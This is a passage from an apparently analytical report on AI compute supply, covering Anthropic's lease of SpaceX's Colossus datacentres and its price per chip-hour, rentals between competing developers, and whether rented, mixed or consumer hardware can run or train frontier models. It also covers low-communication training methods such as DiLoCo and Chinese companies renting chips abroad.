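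Anthropic also plans to depend less on the large cloud companies, through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. It will still rent the compute, but from outside partners who will find the land and power and manage the datacentres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Only its agreement to buy hardware from AMD, which should exceed $20 billion, looks like a step towards owning many chips.

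Anthropic uses most of the compute it rents for its own work. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of its compute bill went on training, research and its own use of Claude, and at most 27% went on serving paying customers. To run more copies of a new model on its own projects, Anthropic could therefore start by moving machines from research to that work.

### How Anthropic came to rent Colossus

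Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the two Colossus datacentres, became one of Anthropic's main suppliers even though it also develops Grok, a direct competitor of Anthropic's Claude. Three months earlier, in February 2026, Musk had written on X that Anthropic's AI hated several groups of people, and called this "misanthropic and evil".

Anthropic needed machines quickly because it had underestimated demand. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic normally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its earlier orders couldn't meet the extra demand, and it had been limiting how much customers could use Claude.

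On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of Colossus 1. It expected to get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". The same day, it doubled a usage limit for subscribers to its coding product. Two weeks later, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote that the company would also expand onto GB200 chips in Colossus 2 throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

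SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus on 20 May that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity was still increasing (quoted in Willison 2026). That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. In the final prospectus, dated 12 June, SpaceX added that notice could begin only after three months and that the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites.

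On 28 May Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". The next day American regulators asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contracts publicly, which it would have to do if its business substantially depended on them. SpaceX therefore had a legal reason to emphasise how easily the deal could end. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's answer that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. SpaceX could also use the capacity for its own models.

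The two companies then enlarged the deal several times. By late September the maximum was $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic's October filing put the maximum at $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can still leave with 90 days' notice, but neither can give that notice before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

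SpaceX's accounts suggest that much of the added capacity arrived on time. In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. That averages $1.68 billion a month, as one would expect partway between the June and December rates. In November, Musk said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, and SpaceX would have to build most of it.

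### The price per chip-hour

In May 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e and the payment at up to $15 billion a year. If that payment covered only Colossus 1, the price per H100e-hour would be:

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760) = $5.71

This is an upper bound, because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, which the calculation leaves out. Including those chips requires an assumption about what they are. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the first site has 276,000 H100e, and earlier reports gave it about 230,000 chips. If SpaceX's figure of 325,000 GPUs is right, about 95,000 of them are in Colossus 2. Assuming that these are all GB200s, at 2.53 H100e each:

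276,000 + (95,000 × 2.53) ≈ 516,000 H100e

$15 billion ÷ (516,000 × 8,760) ≈ $3.32

Anthropic probably paid about $3.30 per H100e-hour, roughly 40% more than SemiAnalysis's price for a one-year H100 contract in March. It seems to have paid extra to get so many machines at once. Anthropic's prospectus says short-term compute usually costs more per unit, but SpaceX had asked for the short term, so Anthropic probably didn't pay much of the premium for flexibility.

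The October terms don't specify a number of chips. At $3.32 an hour, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.3 million H100e, and at $2.35 it would rent about 1.8 million. Both exceed the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in total in December 2025. The SpaceX contracts alone would give Anthropic a headroom of between 2.1 and 2.5 relative to that fleet within a year. The estimate depends heavily on the price, which may have changed when the companies amended the contracts.

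### Other competitors that supply each other

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that Google, like Anthropic, was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, but did not give the terms. So even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, sometimes finds it worthwhile to rent from a competitor.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop their own AI models and also rent computing power to competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, signed a contract with OpenAI in 2025, and agreed that year to supply Meta with $10 billion of cloud capacity over six years. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's longest-standing large suppliers, and Amazon also signed with OpenAI in February 2026. Microsoft supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic.

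Meta also signed contracts with CoreWeave for $14.2 billion, Nebius for $3 billion and reportedly Oracle for $20 billion. Together with the Google contract, these would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year if the Oracle deal also lasts six years. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, which Epoch AI takes as typical for such contracts, Meta would get 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. Its main AI research division was using about a million H100e in December 2025, when little of this rented capacity was available yet.

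### How long delivery takes

Anthropic got Colossus 1 quickly because the chips were already running for SpaceX's own AI division. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using the site on 1 June, 26 days after the announcement. Building the site took much longer, even though xAI worked unusually fast. Construction began in April 2024 in a former Electrolux building, and the first 100,000 H100s were online just over four months later. Colossus 1 reached its present size in July 2025, 15 months after construction began.

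The table compares the delivery times for the main deals.

| Tenant and supplier | Agreement | Delivery | Existing or new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX, Colossus 1 | 6 May 2026 | About 1 June 2026 | Existing |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, first part of Colossus 2 | 20 May 2026 | During June 2026 | In a datacentre already operating but still growing |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, later amendments | By October 2026 | Complete in December 2026, according to Anthropic | Probably many new ones |
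| Anthropic and Amazon | April 2026 | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, up to 5 gigawatts in total | Probably new |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | New |
| Meta and CoreWeave | Late 2025 | At most about a third running in early 2026 | Probably new |
| Meta and Google | 2025 | Probably little by the end of 2025 | Not disclosed |

Agreements are dated by their public announcement, and negotiations may have begun months earlier. Delivery dates after November 2026 are only plans. Even so, the first two deals, for space in datacentres that were already running, took only a few weeks, far less than most of the others. A developer can start using existing chips in a few weeks if their owner agrees to give them up. A large contract for new chips usually takes most of a year to supply much compute, and several years to supply all of it.

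The figure for Meta and CoreWeave comes from CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, on a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year at full size.

SpaceX's later deliveries depend on new construction. 凤凰网 reported that Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs, most of them Blackwells, running at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026. Because this large building programme was already under way, SpaceX could promise Anthropic additional machines within months, which a provider starting with an empty site could not have done.

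### Copies that partner clouds run

Some copies of AI models run on chips that the developer neither owns nor rents. Microsoft has long served OpenAI's models to its own customers from its own chips, and Amazon now does too.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips Microsoft uses for this might add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's own total. For December 2025, that is about 440,000 H100e, or 870,000 at most. The estimate is based on OpenAI's revenue and how it divides its compute between inference and other work. By September, Epoch AI considered 25% a high estimate, so the 50% figure now looks unlikely.

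OpenAI benefits little from these copies. According to Epoch AI, it received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud until the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and it has received none since.

Epoch AI first suggested a similar share for Anthropic, 25%, but later lowered it to roughly 10%. The newer estimate is based on the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies in 2025 as their share of the revenue from selling Claude. If they kept 20% to 40% of each sale, they sold between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion in total. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, a little over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue that year. Since less than half of Anthropic's compute served customers, serving the cloud companies' sales would have taken about a tenth of the total. If those sales were $1.8 billion, the share would be nearly a fifth. Epoch AI's total for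 Anthropic already includes these machines, so adding them to a count of copies would count them twice.

When customers want more of a model, a partner cloud company can move more of its chips to that model without the developer having to sign a lease or raise money. This could matter a good deal for how fast a new system spreads through the economy, but it would help much less if the developer wanted to use copies of the system to work on its next model.

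### Would competitors lease to a developer that was winning?

In ordinary commercial conditions, companies have rented machines to competing AI developers, contrary to the 2024 argument that competition would keep a leading developer from obtaining them. Musk disliked Anthropic's products and was selling a competing one, but he still leased the company a datacentre. The large cloud companies all rent to developers whose models compete with theirs. Anthropic's prospectus warns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", but so far they have kept signing larger contracts.

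Still, none of the companies renting out computing power had to give up much. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reported that SpaceX was already training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and had told investors it had enough capacity for its own AI work. The two sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. If the June deal took 516,000 of these, about 0.9 million remained for SpaceX, whose AI division was using 0.6 million in December 2025. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have a reason beyond rent to cooperate with Anthropic, since they have all invested in it and profit from its success.

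A company that rents out computing power might behave differently if it thought a customer was about to pull far ahead in AI. SpaceX's contracts would let it give notice on one agreement in January 2027, take those machines back in April, and recover the rest by the end of May. It would lose what was recently a third of its revenue, though it says other customers would readily take the capacity. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run much longer, and those companies would find it harder to take back capacity quickly.

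The Colossus deal also affects estimates of rentable capacity. King's count left out xAI's chips because the company didn't sell cloud services, but within months it was renting out a large part of them. Meta may start selling some of its capacity too, according to Epoch AI. Owners may rent out chips they had been keeping for themselves if the rent is high enough or they build something better, so a developer might be able to rent more than the 9 million H100e in King's count.

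No developer has tried to rent most of the market at once. Colossus 1 held about 1.4% of the AI compute running worldwide in March 2026, and the whole June deal covered about 2.6%. To get half of King's 9 million, a developer would need the equivalent of 16 Colossus 1 datacentres. This would cost about $131 billion a year at the June price, more than two and a half times OpenAI's planned spending for 2026, and renting that much would very likely raise the price. Epoch AI thinks the gradual expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused a rise of about 30% in GPU rents in the first months of 2026.

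Such a purchase would also require negotiating with many more parties. At Colossus, Anthropic dealt with one owner that was using the chips itself and had newer ones available. In most of the market, owners have already promised their chips to others, so a developer in a hurry would have to persuade hundreds of tenants to sublet or give up their leases, including some that need the machines to keep their own products running.

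## Engineering tests of whether outside machines can run or train a frontier model

A developer that collected chips from hundreds of tenants would have machines of different ages in many buildings. A trained model can run on any group of chips that can hold its weights and exchange data fast enough, and engineers have tried this on hardware ranging from Nvidia's newest racks to home computers. Training is harder to spread out, and the largest public attempts to train a model over the internet used fewer than 200 chips at a time.

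The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, so public tests rely on open-weight ones. One example is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026. It has about 1.05 trillion weights, also called parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the model uses 49 to 52 billion weights per token. The calculations below use 49 billion.

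### Memory for one copy

In an 8-bit format each weight takes up one byte, so the weights of Large 4 fill about 1,050 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the largest Blackwell chips have 288 GB:

1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, so at least 14 H100s

1,050 ÷ 288 = 3.6, so at least 4 of the larger chips

The chips have to hold all the weights even though each token uses less than 5% of them, because the next token may need different experts.

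They also need room for working data. A model saves some results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Covenant-72B, an open model with 72 billion weights, has 80 layers and saves 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, that is about a third of a megabyte per token, or 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives that model's maximum conversation length as a million tokens. A conversation that long would take 328 GB if the model saved as much per token as Covenant-72B, though many newer designs save less.

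H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 GB of GPU memory, which leaves 230 GB for working data once the 8-bit weights are loaded.

Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) puts the 4-bit version of Large 4 at about 610 GB. That is more than half the 8-bit size, because 4-bit formats add scaling factors for small blocks of weights and usually keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. One server of eight H100s could hold it with 30 GB to spare. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 chips.

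Other models of very different sizes have scored similarly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need 35 H100s at 8 bits per weight. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion and would need four. Tom's Hardware reports that they scored 44 and 42 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 38 for a preview of Large 4. A developer short of suitable machines could therefore gain a lot by making its model smaller.

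### How sharing changes the cost of a copy

Engineers commonly divide one copy among several chips in one of two ways. They can split every layer, so that all the chips read their parts of the weights at once and then combine the results, typically twice per layer. This is fast but needs very good links between the chips. An H100 can exchange about 900 billion bytes a second with the others in its server, but often only about 50 billion with chips in other servers. Alternatively, each machine can hold consecutive layers and pass its result to the next machine. The machines then send little data, but only one at a time works on a given token.

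The second method limits Large 4 to about 68 tokens a second for a single conversation on H100s, since each token requires reading 49 GB at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If 16 H100s read at once, the memory limit rises to over 1,000 tokens a second, but combining their results makes the real speed much lower.

The table gives estimates for many conversations sharing 16 H100s. At SemiAnalysis's March price of $2.35 an hour per chip, the machines cost $37.60 an hour. The estimates assume that the chips reach half their maximum memory speed, that links add 10 milliseconds per token, that each conversation keeps 1 GB of working data, and that tokens are routed to experts at random.

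| Conversations at once | Tokens a second, each | H100s per copy | Cost per copy-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | $37.60 | $124 |
| 16 | 32 | 1 | $2.35 | $21 |
| 64 | 20 | 0.25 | $0.59 | $8 |
| 200 | 18 | 0.08 | $0.19 | $3 |

The first few conversations slow each other down considerably because each uses different experts, so the chips have to read more weights. At 64 conversations, the chips already read nearly all the experts at every step, so further conversations add little time. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens written, which suggests that the last row is about right.

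This explains much of the range in the earlier calculation of what a developer could bid for chips. One fast copy of this model occupies 16 H100s. When 200 slower copies run together, each occupies less than a tenth of an H100 and writes 18 tokens a second, which is still more than the ten that Davidson counted as equivalent to one person thinking. A developer running thousands of copies on its own projects could easily fill such batches if each group of machines had enough memory left for the working data.

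### Older chips and mixed hardware

The A100 and H100 lack Blackwell's 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, but they can store weights in that format and convert them before use. Engineers have done this with Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights. Its 8-bit version needs a server with eight H200s and would not fit in the 640 GB of eight H100s. Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists both the H100 and the A100 as suitable for the 4-bit version. According to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a user guide from vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, the 4-bit version runs as fast on these older chips as the 8-bit version would. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* reports that the 4-bit version performs worse beyond 64,000 tokens, and coding agents often work with more text than that.

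Nvidia got a larger memory saving with its own Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights. It shrank the model from 1,121 GB in 16-bit form to 352 GB, which cut the number of H100s needed to hold it from 15 to 5. Nvidia says accuracy stayed the same on nearly every benchmark. The same compressed file runs on both Hopper and Blackwell chips.

Older chips can therefore hold large models, but they may serve far fewer users. On Mistral Large 3, a rack of 72 GB200 chips performs up to ten times as well as H200s, by Nvidia's own figures. It produces over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, enough for 125,000 users at 40 tokens a second each. Nvidia has an incentive to publish its best case. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H200, so the H100e count would understate the GB200's advantage fourfold if the tenfold figure applies per chip. H100e also understates the A100, as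 it does Frontier's chips, because an A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e but reads memory about 60% as fast as an H100.

Mixing old and new chips within one copy of the model wastes the new ones, since each step has to wait for the slowest chip. It is simpler to put whole copies on each type of machine and send requests to whichever copy is free, which needs no fast connection between buildings.

Mixed hardware could also suit the Nvidia design mentioned earlier, in which one group of chips processes the prompt and another generates the answer. But the first group has to send its working data to the second. For the 33 GB conversation above, that takes under a second at 50 GB a second and more than four minutes over a 1-gigabit internet connection, so the two groups should be in the same datacentre.

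### Machines joined over ordinary networks

Suppose 14 machines in different cities each have one H100 and a share of Large 4's layers, and a message takes 20 milliseconds to reach the next machine. Each token then spends 280 milliseconds in transit and about 15 being processed, so the copy generates about 3.4 tokens a second. The machines pass on only a few tens of kilobytes per token, so bandwidth isn't the bottleneck. Splitting each layer across the cities would be far too slow, because a model with 80 layers would need about 160 exchanges per token, or more than three seconds of waiting.

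Tests of this approach have given similar speeds. Petals, an open-source system from 2022 that spreads a model's layers over volunteers' machines, ran a model with 176 billion weights on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. Total output needn't fall as much as the speed of each conversation, because a machine can work on one conversation while another is in transit. With 20 conversations in progress, the 14 machines would produce about 68 tokens a second, the same as the limit for a single conversation in one datacentre. Each machine would still be idle more than 90% of the time, so the machines could take on more conversations if they had enough memory for the working data. This could suit a developer with a lot of research to do and no customers waiting, if machines rarely dropped out.

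### Consumer machines

Few home computers can hold a trillion weights. Apple's most expensive desktops are the main exception because their processors share one large memory. The Hugging Face team ran Large 4 on a Mac with 512 GB at about 15 tokens a second, Spider's Web reports. That machine can't hold the 8-bit or 4-bit version, so the team must have used one of the smaller files made by volunteers, which go down to 233 GB, or roughly one or two bits per weight. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much this compression reduces quality.

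A 512 GB Mac can also hold a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion weights and takes up 418 GB, according to Pinggy, a networking company. The official version of Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, about three times the Mac's memory. In *I tried to run GLM-5.2 on a 64GB Mac*, Borio (2026) ran a 244 GB version of GLM-5.2 by leaving most of the weights on disk, and the model generated about two tokens a second.

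These tests show that a determined owner can run a large model at home, but they are weak evidence that home computers could add much to a developer's fleet. It would take about 235 of the large Macs, each producing 15 tokens a second, to match the estimated output of 16 H100s running 200 conversations, though a Mac could produce somewhat more in total by handling several conversations at once.

Gaming computers are much less suitable. Spider's Web describes a typical one as having 16 to 32 GB of ordinary memory and a graphics card with somewhat over 10 GB. Running the 8-bit version of Large 4 would take 66 gaming computers with 16 GB cards, joined by home internet connections. Gaming computers can run small models, such as Mistral's Ministral 3 series, which have 3 to 14 billion weights. A developer might use such models for simple parts of a larger job, but they would not be copies of its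 frontier model.

### How training can tolerate slow links

In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, a list of small changes that would improve the weights. The chips average their gradients before taking the next step. For a model with 72 billion weights, a gradient at 32 bits per number is 288 GB. Sending it once over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 38 minutes, and a training run needs more than 100,000 steps.

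In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which lets sites work alone for most of the time. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the sites as "islands" with poor connections between them. The method repeats five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
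2. Each site trains by itself for a fixed number of steps, *H*.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
4. The sites exchange and average these differences.
5. A second training rule uses the average to update the shared weights, and every site continues from the result.

With *M* sites, starting weights θ and new weights θₘ at site *m*, the average in step 4 is:

Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

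*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, notes that adding momentum to the update in step 5 produces a much better model than only averaging the sites' weights. Momentum carries over part of the direction of earlier updates.

Exchanging data every *H* steps cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*, but the sites still send everything at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, which has little effect on quality if the delay is short.

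Fewer exchanges tend to make the model slightly worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares small language models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 for ordinary training, 35.4 for DiLoCo with an exchange every 128 steps, and 36.4 with an exchange every 512 steps. With four machines, the 128-step version did better than ordinary training. Lengthening the interval from 128 to 512 steps cut traffic from 94 GB to 24 GB. The paper's traffic figure for ordinary training is 200,000 GB, about 17 times what the greater number of exchanges would account for, so it was probably calculated differently.

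Sites may still have to wait for each other at every exchange, particularly on consumer-grade connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces this waiting by keeping the sites' weights only approximately the same, which lets most of the exchange happen while they train. In its experiments, chip utilization was much higher than with DiLoCo, and training results ranged from comparable to almost the same.

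### The largest runs over the internet

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they believe is the largest training run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the paper on the method they used, gives a maximum of 20 participants training at once. If each had only the minimum, they would have had 160 B200s in total, or about 400 H100e.

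Participants exchanged differences every 30 steps and compressed them heavily. Each one divided its differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. Against 32 bits for every number, this shrinks each exchange by a factor of:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 146

Each participant recorded what it had left out and added most of it to the next round, so small but consistent changes were eventually included.

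Because anyone could join, the system also needed protection against cheating. A validator tested whether each contribution improved the model on small samples of text. To catch participants who copied someone else's work, it gave a bad score to those whose contributions helped more on random data than on their assigned data. The system kept a few more participants than it needed, to replace any that dropped out.

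The table compares the result with two earlier training runs over the internet and two models trained on conventional clusters. Compute is calculated as six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
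|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

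Covenant-72B roughly matches the two cluster-trained models, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data have improved since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. A better test would be to train the same model on the same data in a single cluster, which they did only at a small scale.

The time lost to communication depends on connection speed. Each participant had to send about 2 GB per exchange and, with 20 taking part, download about 37 GB. If eight B200s run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the 30 steps between exchanges take about 11 minutes. At 1 gigabit a second, the transfers would add about five minutes, leaving the chips idle for about a third of the time. At 10 gigabits a second, the chips would be idle for about 5% of the time. These estimates assume that no transfer overlaps with training. In practice, the shortage of participants also caused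 delay, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target.

Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and a developer can't close that gap by adding participants alone. Each Covenant-72B participant processed 393,000 tokens per step. With 150 participants, the combined batch would be about 60 million tokens, reportedly the size of GPT-4's largest batches, and beyond some size a larger batch adds little. Those 150 participants would still have only about 3,000 H100e. Using more chips therefore requires bigger sites. A bigger site finishes its steps sooner, so it needs a faster connection to avoid waiting.

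Every site also has to hold a complete copy of the model being trained, and training takes far more memory than running the model. A common setup uses 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide each training step. For a model the size of Large 4, this comes to 16.8 TB per site, which requires at least 210 H100s.

### Failures and uneven machines

A training run on scattered machines has to continue when some of them fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 2.4 million chips will have a failure about every 13 seconds. In ordinary training, and in earlier versions of DiLoCo, one failed or slow machine can hold up all the others.

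*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this dependence. Each group of chips trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program. For each fragment of the model's weights, the program waits for a minimum number of groups to report, then waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It combines the reports it has received, counting groups that have processed more data more heavily, and sends out the update. A group that breaks down picks up the latest weights when it returns.

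The Google team modelled what share of a cluster's time would go to useful training. With 2.4 million chips, the share was 40% for one tightly connected group that could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 86% when the chips were divided into 16 groups. With 150,000 chips, the shares were 88% and 99%. These chip counts and failures were simulated, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The team reports that the models performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones on both text and images.

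This work is relevant to rented capacity because chips from several providers would differ in speed and become unavailable at different times. But each group in this system is still a well-connected cluster, so the method would not make a run on thousands of isolated servers feasible.

### An older projection for a national network

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a network of American datacentres could support by 2030. It expected total datacentre capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90, with 60 going to work other than AI. Of the remaining 30 gigawatts, it guessed that the largest company would have a third and could use 80% of that for one run:

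30 × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 gigawatts

Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, the range was 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Epoch's analysis found that distance would not be a serious obstacle. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, the delay per exchange would be 110 milliseconds, which would allow about 240 million updates in 300 days. Bandwidth was a tighter limit. With one 51-terabit switch at each site, an exchange for a model with 16 trillion weights would take about five seconds and limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch expected companies to install enough switches and fibre by 2030 to raise this limit to at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

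Epoch's power estimates for 2030 now look low. At about 890 H100e per megawatt, the 20.2 million H100e running worldwide in March 2026 need roughly 23 gigawatts for computing equipment alone. That worldwide figure is already three-quarters of Epoch's central estimate for American AI datacentres in 2030. Outsiders expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least half of the 10 gigawatts in Epoch's central estimate for the largest company in 2030.

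The bandwidth needed also looks smaller than it did in 2024, because Epoch assumed that sites would exchange full gradients at every step. With Covenant-72B's compression, a site training a model with 16 trillion weights would send about 440 GB per exchange, which takes 35 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. Nobody has publicly tested this near that size, and the low end of Epoch's range is about 40,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The projection is more believable for a company linking its own large datacentres, as Google reportedly did to train Gemini Ultra, than for one building a network from whatever it can rent.

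### Which machines suit which work

The table gives rough judgements of how much of each kind of outside capacity could technically do each job with a model of about a trillion weights. It doesn't cover whether the chips are available or whether a developer would trust their owners with the model's weights.

| Machines | Many separate copies | One fast copy | Training a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
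| Rentable datacentre chips | 80–90% | About half | Only the largest sites, or several linked by fast fibre |
| Public supercomputers | About a third now, most after software work | A small part | None at the scale of Grok 4 |
| Consumer graphics cards | Almost none | None | None |

The first figure is high because most rentable chips are recent. An eight-chip server of Hoppers or Blackwells can hold a 4-bit trillion-weight model, though the model barely fits on H100s. Google's and Amazon's chips need different software, which Anthropic already has for Claude. The remaining 10–20% allows for smaller cards and chips without good links. A single copy runs fastest on Blackwells in large racks. Blackwells made up about 60% of the Hopper and Blackwell compute that Nvidia had sold by October 2025, but some are in smaller servers.

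Technical limits would therefore rule out perhaps a fifth of the roughly 7.5 million H100e for rent in spring 2026. If a developer could rent all of the rest, it could run about 80 million copies of Large 4, at the number of copies per H100e in the last row of the cost table. It could run fewer copies of a larger frontier model.

Nvidia chips, which standard software supports well, provide about 50,000 of the 160,000 H100e in the ten public machines counted earlier. AMD chips provide a similar amount and would need some adaptation, while Aurora's Intel chips would probably need more. These machines are too small to train a model like Grok 4 in a reasonable time, but they could train a lesser one. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, or about 9,600 H100e, and JUPITER has 2.5 times that.

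Chips suited only to running separate copies of a model can still contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a training program adjusts its weights based on the results. Mistral spent three weeks on reinforcement learning between the preview of Large 4 and its release. Scattered servers can produce the attempts and send the text, which takes little bandwidth, to one cluster that updates the weights. The servers then have to download the new weights, which takes about 14 minutes for an 8-bit copy of Large 4 at 10 gigabits a second.

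## Limits on who may rent, and AI systems acting alone

Most rentable chips could run a frontier model, but laws and suppliers' policies can stop some customers from renting them. Chinese AI companies are the clearest example. US export controls prohibit selling them Nvidia's Blackwell chips and require approval for sales of the older H200. Until November 2026, however, they could rent the same chips in other countries without breaking any rule the US government enforced. They probably rented about as much American computing power abroad as they had in China.

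### How much Chinese companies rent

King estimated the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is her count of every chip available to rent, so using that many would leave none for anyone else. The lower figure comes from press reports of actual rentals, and she thought the true amount was probably close to it if those reports were accurate.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on China and technology, gives a somewhat higher figure. Its author ran a Monte Carlo simulation with a range for each known cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, plus a factor for undiscovered leases. The table shows the result alongside his estimates for the rest of China's compute in early 2026.

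| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these medians, renting gave Chinese companies as a group a headroom of about 1.6. A second ChinaTalk article, working back from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models, also arrived at a total of roughly 2.8 million. The agreement makes the total more credible but does little to confirm the rented part, since errors in the rented and smuggled counts could cancel out. The smuggled count is also sensitive to single reports, as news of one plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median for chips smuggled in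 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Cloud providers could settle much of the question, but they don't publish the figures. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that datacentres abroad would supply 24% of China's compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's median estimates put the share at 36%. The difference is unsurprising given how wide the ranges are, and rental is a large minority of the total in both cases.

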